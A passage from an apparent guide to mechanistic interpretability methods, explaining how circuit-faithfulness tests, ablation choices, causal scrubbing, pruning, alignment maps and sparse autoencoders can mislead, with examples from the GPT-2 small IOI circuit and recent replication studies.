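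One small case study suggests that transcoders can sometimes separate meanings that neurons combine. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 were active, and each also responded to unrelated things. The transcoder's features combined two to four neurons each, and some of these features responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model represents such concepts or the transcoder has constructed them.

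## Test a circuit by intervening on the network

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by testing a circuit made of the network's own attention heads and MLPs instead of using a replacement model. They usually measure circuit faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything else is ablated. A high score doesn't establish that the circuit works in the same way as the full network, because ablating the rest can change how the circuit's parts behave.

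### How to run the test

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe a version of the test that works on the connections between components. For subject-verb agreement, the steps are:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet" calls for "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet" calls for "is".
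2. Choose a metric, such as the probability of plural verbs minus the probability of singular ones.
3. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
4. Run it on the clean prompt, but send the saved activations along every connection outside the circuit.
5. Compare the metric with its value in the full network.

In step 4, the input to a component $v$ is

$$\sum_{u} \left[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1-i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right]$$

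where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z'_u$ is $u$'s output on the corrupted prompt, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. The value of $z_u$ may not be what $u$ would normally produce on the clean prompt, since $u$ may itself have received corrupted inputs.

To compare tasks, Hanna and colleagues rescale the circuit's result $m$ using the full network's results on the clean prompts ($b$) and the corrupted ones ($b'$):

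$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

If the full network scores 0.6 on clean prompts and −0.4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 0.45 has a faithfulness of 0.85. Researchers aimed for at least that level in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, using only 1–2% of its 32,491 connections.

Earlier work often skipped this test and instead checked whether an automatic method had found the same components as a published circuit. Overlap can be misleading because one missing connection may disable a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is a fast method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters. Its circuits usually overlap well with published ones, but its circuits for subject-verb agreement were completely unfaithful until they included 1,000 connections. Unlike the other methods, EAP had not given a high score to the essential connection from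 the input to the first MLP.

Overlap between circuits is also weak evidence of whether two tasks share a mechanism. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming a capital's country with one for naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds. The circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

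### A circuit that recovered 87% of the behaviour

The best-known circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*. It explains how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that names two people and then has one of them give something to the other. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over a drink, the next word should be "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit has 26 attention heads, and its main steps are:

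- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

In the full network, the logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average. With the heads outside the circuit ablated, the difference was 0.46 smaller, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. (This is separate from the 87% completeness gap described earlier.)

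The 87% depends on leaving every MLP in place. When the researchers ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the network could no longer do the task. The result therefore supports only the claim that these 26 heads are nearly enough when the MLPs are intact.

The result also depends on what the researchers put in place of the ablated heads. Suppose a head outputs 6 when the answer is the first name and 4 when it is the second. Later layers may use the average of 5 as a sign that a name comes next, and the deviation from 5 to tell which name. Zero ablation removes both pieces of information. Mean ablation replaces the output with 5, which removes only the information about which name. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another prompt, which may indicate the wrong name but still indicates that a name comes next.

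The IOI researchers found zero ablation noisy, so they replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences keep the grammar but have no repeated name. Averages over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the information that one name was repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect.

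### How much the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same IOI circuit in other reasonable ways:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one of them.
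- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the positions the circuit specifies, lowered the score.
- Averaging over more of the three-name sentences raised the score.

The IOI circuit specifies particular connections at particular token positions, so the most direct test is the version that ablates connections and distinguishes token positions. In that version, the median score was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. If the original researchers had seen this result, they would have had less confidence in their circuit and might have chosen different connections.

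The order of the names also affects the score. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when the wrong name came first ("When John and Mary...") than when the right name did. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in four circuits that EAP found on different kinds of IOI sentence. Even the circuit found on sentences with the right name first scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on the others.

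The score also depends on how it is averaged across prompts, even with the same experimental results. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences before dividing gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The IOI researchers averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they calculated the percentages first, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, as can happen when the full network's difference is close to zero. The circuit matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and even the middle half of the prompts' scores covered a range of up to 50 percentage points.

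Different ablations can test different claims about a circuit. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that engineers compiled from a program, so its true workings are known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection matters only because it carries the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information unchanged, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zeroing removes information the program needs. Three automatic methods that relied on resampling looked flawed when their results were compared with the circuit required under zeroing. Miller and colleagues found that all three perfectly recovered the circuit required under resampling.

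A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all should therefore use zero ablation. Mean ablation suits a narrower claim about how the network selects which name to output.

### Sufficiency, necessity and backup heads

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour by ablating the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains. To test whether the circuit is necessary, they ablate it instead and see whether the behaviour disappears.

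A researcher can also run the network on a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's activations from the clean prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a weaker test of sufficiency, because the restored information can reach the output through connections outside the circuit.

Completeness, as described earlier, requires the circuit and the full network to remain alike when the same parts are missing from both. Minimality requires every part of the circuit to matter. For each part $v$, there must be some set of other parts $K$ for which

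$$\left|F(C \setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)\right|$$

is large, where $C$ is the circuit and $F$ is its average logit difference. Removing $v$ alone isn't enough, because a duplicate part could hide its effect.

Every part of the IOI circuit passed, though some parts had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* notes that faithfulness is a single measurement, whereas completeness and minimality involve searching through circuits. Even a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can test only a sample.

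The search is worth doing because an incomplete circuit can score better on faithfulness than a more complete one. The IOI researchers also tried a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full network's, while their main circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed a whole class of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full network, the network often did much better than the circuit, which showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

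Backup heads accounted for much of what the circuit was missing. When the researchers ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected eight of these "backup name-mover heads". Four behaved much like ordinary name movers. The other four had different attention patterns, and one of them seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The researchers suspected that the network had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

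This makes "necessary" ambiguous. The name-mover heads normally supply the answer, yet the network can perform almost as well without them. Ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs without a head after the rest of the network has adjusted. Path patching, which the IOI researchers introduced, changes the head's output only along its direct routes to the logits. Later heads still receive the original output and don't compensate, so path patching measures the head's own contribution. A large effect from path patching therefore doesn't show that the network needs the head.

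### Causal scrubbing

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what its parts compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests for this error. If a component conveys only one piece of information, replacing its activation with the one from any other input that matches on that information should leave the behaviour unchanged.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the method on a model that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Suppose someone claims that one component conveys only whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. The sequences "(())" and "())(" both have equal numbers, but only "(())" is balanced. If inserting the component's activation from "())(" into a run on "(())" changes the model's answer, the component must convey something more, perhaps about the order of the brackets.

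The IOI researchers ran a similar test on their duplicate-token heads and induction heads. They believed that these heads pass later ones the position where "John" first appeared, but not which name it is. Patching in activations from sentences with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while altering the position information had at least 88% of it. This is much better evidence about what information the heads pass on than an ablation that removes everything at once.

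Full causal scrubbing applies such swaps separately along every route from input to output. In GPT-2 small, a route can go through any one of 12 heads or none at each layer, and then through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 options at each of 12 layers, or $26^{12}$ routes (nearly $10^{17}$), even without counting token positions. Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable for this reason.

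A vague hypothesis also passes easily. A hypothesis that a component conveys everything about the input permits no swaps, so it can't fail. Researchers usually report the average loss, in which errors on different inputs can cancel. Checking the loss on each input avoids this.

### Patching a direction can open an unused route

Researchers often suspect that a concept occupies only one direction within an activation, so they patch that direction and leave the rest alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are activations from two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

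$$h_B + \left(v\cdot(h_A-h_B)\right)v$$

In the earlier two-number example, $h_A=(1,0)$, $h_B=(-1,0)$ and $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The formula therefore gives $(0,1)$, and the patch activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

Patching the whole activation exposes the illusion. It turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, because no later component reads the first number. A result is therefore suspect if patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the entire component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023), the source of this example, shows that the illusion also occurs when researchers patch several directions together, with a demonstration on the IOI task.

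### Circuits that pruning created

Automatic pruning searches for a small set of parts that performs well when everything else is ablated. A 2026 replication by a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program shows how this search can produce a circuit that the full network doesn't use.

The researcher was following up a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues on weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero. The hope is that networks with few connections will contain small, readable circuits. The replication mostly supported the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary models for the same performance, although the advantage was weaker on one of its three tasks. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several checks suggested that they did not describe what the full models were doing.

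One check used a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned. The ordinary task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita ran," with "she", or with "he" for a man's name. In the nonsense task, the correct continuation was "when" for women's names and "is" for men's. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes (single units of an activation, not whole heads) with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size carries some information. But high accuracy with 30 nodes is not enough to show that the model already had a mechanism for the task.

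Another check compared the same parts before and after pruning. In the full model, an attention head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, that head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the parts pruning kept were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. It therefore leaves out how the full model finds the name. In a circuit for punctuation, one node distinguished questions from other sentences after pruning but not in the full model, so labelling it a "question detector" from its behaviour in the circuit would have been wrong about the model.

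The clearest failure came from a simplified version of IOI, with prompts such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged". The right answer is "her", which refers to Rita. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names are female, the second rule wrongly gives "him".

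The full model succeeded on 81% of prompts in which the names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran pruning 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 runs that performed well on opposite-gender prompts. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Neither the training prompts nor more prompts of the same kind could have revealed this failure.

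The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether training sparse models is worthwhile. Zero ablation may have made the problem worse. The researcher chose it because it gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, even though its circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes.

### Higher-scoring circuits that behave worse

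Better search won't solve the problem if the score sometimes ranks circuits wrongly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors by comparing pairs of equal-sized circuits. They gave each circuit a standard faithfulness score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full network's. They also measured how often its answers agreed with the full network's on 100 new prompts, using resample ablation. On one task, which asks for a year later than a given one, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

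The circuits came from four automatic methods on four language-model tasks, including IOI. EAP and EAP-IG rank connections using gradients, which EAP-IG takes at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which ones to keep.

| Method | Pairs misranked with resampling | Average loss in performance | Pairs misranked with zero ablation | Average loss in performance |
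|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% | 4.07 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% | 1.44 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% | 1.40 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% | 11.75 points |

The losses are averages over the misranked pairs, and they are small with resampling. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is about three answers in 300. Some of these misrankings may reflect chance differences between the prompts used for scoring and those used for testing. Others could arise because a tiny change in probability can switch the top answer, while a much larger change may leave it the same.

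Some misranked circuits differed widely in performance. When Geng and colleagues made their own alternatives by swapping parts in and out of published circuits, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs on the task about years. In those pairs, the higher-scoring circuit performed 25.5 points worse on average. Which ablation misranks fewer pairs also depends on the task. In comparisons with the published circuits, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs on IOI and zero ablation misranked 3.9%. On the task about years, mean ablation misranked 1.7% and zero ablation 55.6%.

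Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. During the test, the parts inside a circuit still compute their outputs, but some of their inputs are replaced with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. A circuit can score well because it happens to work well with those replacements, even if another circuit reproduces the network's answers better.

To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a performance difference of at least half a point. They restored some of the full network's original signals outside both circuits and recalculated the scores. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that put the better circuit ahead, and in 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

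The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made success more likely, but a restoration counted only if it also worked on prompts the search had not used. This is good evidence that altered inputs contribute to the selected failures, but it doesn't show how many misrankings they cause in general. The restored signals may also give a circuit information it could not have computed itself, so restoration doesn't provide a better faithfulness score.

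Geng and colleagues measured each circuit's agreement with the full network while everything outside the circuit was ablated, so even their better-performing circuits may use the wrong mechanism. They acknowledge that they showed errors in ranking circuits by behaviour but did not identify which circuits are mechanistically correct.

### Making the test harder to pass

One remedy is to ablate different subsets of the components outside the circuit. If one of these components adds 3 to the right answer's logit and another subtracts 3, ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so both look irrelevant. Ablating only one changes the logit by 3, which shows that the component matters. Researchers who decompose networks by their weights have seen pruning exploit this kind of cancellation, and they suggest ablating random subsets or having an adversary choose the most damaging ones.

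An adversary that can choose different ablations for each input can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise, so the test requires it to use the same ablations for a whole batch of inputs. A circuit that passes this test is better supported than one that works only when everything outside it is ablated.

Another remedy addresses the network's normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the full network's stream has size 10 and includes 2 units of support for "she". After division, that support is 0.2. If a pruned circuit has only 1 unit of support but a stream of size 2, its support after division is 0.5, so it favours "she" more strongly than the full network does, despite having half the evidence.

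The weight-sparse replication prevented this by fixing the divisor at its value in the full model. The circuits then had to be much larger to perform equally well. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger model but worse in a smaller one, so the evidence that fixing the divisor produces more faithful circuits is mixed. The difference between the models may be due to luck in the pruning settings, which the researcher tuned only once for each model and task.

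Nonsense tasks are useful controls. If pruning finds a circuit of similar size and accuracy for a task the network never learned, the original result is weak evidence of how the network works. The nonsense task should resemble the real one, as in the pronoun experiment, which changed only the required words.

The new inputs in a test should include kinds absent from the search, particularly those on which rival explanations disagree. The same-gender prompts in the replication were inputs of this kind. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* also shows how much the kind of input can matter. A circuit that EAP found on IOI sentences with two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three.

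Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict how the full network will behave on new inputs. This requires no ablation, so it avoids context distortion. If GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" because only "John" appears twice, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. The IOI researchers added a sentence that repeated "Mary", such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The network favoured the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The result supports the general idea that the network detects repeated names, but it doesn't confirm the particular heads. The researchers noted that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

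## Check whether other explanations or other settings do as well

An explanation that passes its tests may be one of many that would have passed. A faithfulness score can't show this, because it measures only one circuit. To find out, researchers have to test other explanations of the same network and repeat the analysis with other settings they could reasonably have chosen.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

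If a network is small enough, researchers can try every explanation of it. Méloux and colleagues did this for a network that computes XOR, a function that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. An interpretation of a whole circuit was valid only if the gates fitted together from each layer to the next. Even so, each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total.

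Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry it out. One algorithm for XOR computes OR and AND, and returns 1 if OR is true and AND is false. On the inputs 1 and 0, it returns 1. Suppose a group of neurons stores the result of AND. If we replace their activations with those from a run on 1 and 1, where AND is true, the network's answer should change to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to neurons with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

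Larger networks had more valid circuit interpretations. The median was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

These totals may exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has just four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so there are few cases in which a wrong explanation could fail. But the problem remained with richer data. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

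When many explanations work, the evidence supports only an equivalence class of algorithms, which is a serious problem for the claim that the network uses one particular algorithm. It may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

### Alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm

In larger networks, a step of an algorithm may be spread across many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new set of variables. They assign some of the variables to each step and measure IIA by swapping those variables between inputs. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

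Without that restriction, the test can lose its meaning. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will align any algorithm for a task with any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
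- Every input produces a different activation at each layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

The last two assumptions show how the alignment works. Because every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and compute the value of any step in any algorithm. After a swap, the map can convert the new variables into whichever activation produces the algorithm's answer. The map therefore computes the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to produce the output.

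The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the IOI task works out the order of the names and uses it to choose one. With a flexible non-linear map, they reached perfect IIA on held-out prompts, even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, the 410-million-parameter model came close to perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained.

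On a simpler task, IIA for one of the three algorithms stayed at around 50% with every kind of map, perhaps because the maps were still not flexible enough. But the results on random models are enough to show that high IIA with a flexible map is weak evidence about a network.

Restricting the map to linear functions makes the test informative again, but researchers have to defend that assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map could miss a mechanism that uses those concepts. They know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. A sensible check is to train the same kind of map on a copy of the network with random weights. If it fits the algorithm just as well there, its success on the trained network is almost no evidence of what the network learned.

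### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Random networks are a useful control for SAEs too. Researchers often score a feature by asking a language model to describe it and checking whether the description predicts when the feature activates on new text. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), these scores don't distinguish a trained transformer from one with random weights.

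A random network still passes on information about the words in its input, so an SAE could find a feature that activates on "river" even though the network has learned nothing about rivers. The score measures how well a description fits a feature, and Joshi and colleagues point out that it doesn't confirm the feature's causal role. To support a claim about what a model has learned, a researcher needs a result that the random network doesn't reproduce, such as an intervention with a specific predicted effect on the model's answers.

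### Features that change with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, varying the random seed that determines an SAE's starting values. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds, and they saw similar instability in three language models. Changing the seed should make little difference if SAEs simply uncovered the features a network uses.

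The share of features that recur also depends on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs were less stable than an older type, even at the same sparsity. The share therefore reflects the method as well as the network, as it did for transcoders, where features that matched neurons recurred most reliably.

Reconstruction scores do not reveal this. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained eight TopK SAEs on one layer of Pythia-70M, varying the seed or the data order. Their FVU ranged only from 0.1090 to 0.1094.

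Match rates may overstate some of the disagreement between seeds. When Li transferred an attribution graph from one seed's SAEs to another's, much of the graph disappeared, but the missing part involved features that had scored just below the second seed's cutoff. A feature that narrowly misses the cutoff gets a coefficient of zero, just as an irrelevant feature does.

The same cutoff makes graphs fragile within a single seed. Li tested five published pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers. Setting one feature to zero in the earlier layer changed which features the later SAE selected in 74–89% of cases, whereas a standard attribution graph treats that selection as fixed.

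SAEs trained with different seeds can also describe the same information with different directions. Suppose a network stores some information in a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 45 and 135 degrees. Both cover the same plane, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any direction in the other, so a matching test would find no shared features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that, across 96 seeds, individual unstable features rarely reappeared but the subspaces they spanned did. A claim that a small subspace carries some information may therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about a single feature does not.

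### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the dictionary size also raises doubt about whether SAEs are converging on a basic set of units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared features across sizes. Some features in a larger SAE resembled those in a smaller one, while others captured information the smaller one had missed. These results alone leave open the possibility that training ever larger SAEs would eventually produce a complete set.

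However, the features of a large dictionary can also be divided. The same researchers trained "meta-SAEs", which break an SAE's feature directions into interpretable parts. A feature for Marie Curie, for instance, might combine parts for science and for Poland. They conclude that larger SAEs are unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every task, and that the choice of size is subjective. They are unsure whether basic units exist.

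A researcher who names a feature in a claim should say which dictionary it came from and check whether a similar feature appears when the dictionary is trained with another seed and at another size.

### Measuring how alike two circuits are

For circuits, researchers need to know whether two of them contain the same parts and whether they behave in the same way.

The Jaccard overlap compares their parts. It is the number of edges (connections between components) that both circuits contain, divided by the number that at least one of them contains:

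$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If circuit A has edges 1 to 4 and circuit B has edges 3 to 6, they share two of the six edges, so the overlap is 0.33. A difference in size also limits the overlap. If A has 10 edges and B has 1,000, the overlap can't exceed 0.01, even if B contains all of A.

Cohen's kappa compares behaviour. Suppose each of two circuits answers 80 out of 100 prompts correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 prompts and both to be wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds this chance level $p_e$:

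$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the circuits agree on 84 prompts, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. If they agree on 68, kappa is 0, even though 68% sounds like substantial agreement.

### Searching again with other prompts and settings

Automatic methods typically score each edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the result depends on the prompts. When they measured each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used EAP, a faster approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

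Averaging reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts leaves an uncertainty of about 10% of the mean. But an edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so when its average is close to the cutoff, a small change can still add or remove it.

The researchers repeated the search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Each time, they used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original prompts and allows repeats. The mean overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.56. It was 0.79 when they generated new prompts of the same kind and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. The bootstrap's lowest figure is odd because the method is meant to imitate drawing new data. The paper attributes the difference to sampling noise in individual edges, but this doesn't fully explain why new prompts caused less noise.

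Changing the method had larger effects. On the task of naming a later year, seven combinations of settings were tried on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits had almost the same error, disagreeing with the full model on 19–20% of prompts. Yet when one of these six was used as the reference, its overlap with the other five ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had no reason to suspect that the others gave such different circuits.

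Their IOI results for the same model are less informative because those circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. It isn't surprising that circuits that fail at the task also differ from each other.

Some instability comes from limited data or crude approximations, which better methods can reduce, so instability alone does not prove that the right explanation is impossible to identify. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a method called CEAP finds more consistent circuits than EAP-IG when the data change, with similar faithfulness. It also reports that differently worded templates activate distinct circuits, so mixing templates in one search may cause some of the instability. In image classifiers, *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports circuit overlaps above 0.95 across 40 seeds, even for the least stable categories.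 A stable method can still be wrong if it makes the same mistake every time.

Some conclusions need less stability than others. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of SAE features in Gemma-2-2B to build steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. When the researchers resampled the examples of sycophancy, the two circuits had an edge overlap of only 0.58, but the steering vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Averaging over many features had hidden the differences between the circuits. These results give much more support to the claim that the vector reduces sycophancy than to a claim about any particular edge.

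Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their edges.

### Different circuits that do the same job

A low overlap would matter less if the circuits were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to copy the sixth.

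The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of them. They took three samples for each condition and ran ACDC on all of them, which gave 75 circuits. The mean overlap between circuits from different bands fell from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more. Someone comparing only the edges might have concluded that the models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words.

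The researchers tested that conclusion and found little support for it. They started with the edges found in every condition and added the edges found in only one band. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas specialised edges should have helped mainly with words from their own band. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with only the edges common to all five.

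Repeated searches on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, but a circuit from one sample was just as accurate on another sample's test prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many valid circuits. They also ran the tests on small transformers they trained to follow two different rules, and detected the difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms.

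The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common ones, but circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits found on common words being smaller. A circuit can therefore capture the same basic mechanism but lack edges it needs for other inputs.

The result also depends on testing individual edges. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge from any component in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Doing so raised the accuracy of the shared edges by as much as 85 percentage points, which could easily make an incomplete circuit look complete.

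Circuits aren't interchangeable in every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for different versions of entity binding, the task of keeping track of which description belongs to which thing. On one version, its own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while a circuit from another version had 39%. The two circuits had an edge overlap of 0.46, higher than the average between bands in two of the Pythia models, where circuits mostly transferred well. A researcher therefore can't tell from overlap alone whether two circuits are interchangeable, but can find out by testing each circuit on the other's prompts.

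### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which tests whether two competent analysts would describe the same system in the same way, reached a much less reassuring conclusion. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation, and Mahale argues that a circuit-based account is worth filing only if a second analyst with the same tool would file a compatible one. Mahale preregistered the study, fixing the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

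Mahale studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the source of corrupted prompts, the score, the threshold for selecting a circuit, the prompt wording and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which third of the layers dominated and how widely the circuit was spread.

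The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement, a widely spread circuit mainly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses, and the next, a sparse circuit mainly in late layers, came from 28.5%. Fixing the choice of score reduced disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing any other single choice left it above 70%.

The median edge overlap was 4%. Differences in circuit size explain much of this low figure, so it doesn't by itself show that the analyses found almost unrelated circuits. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so the overlap could not have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

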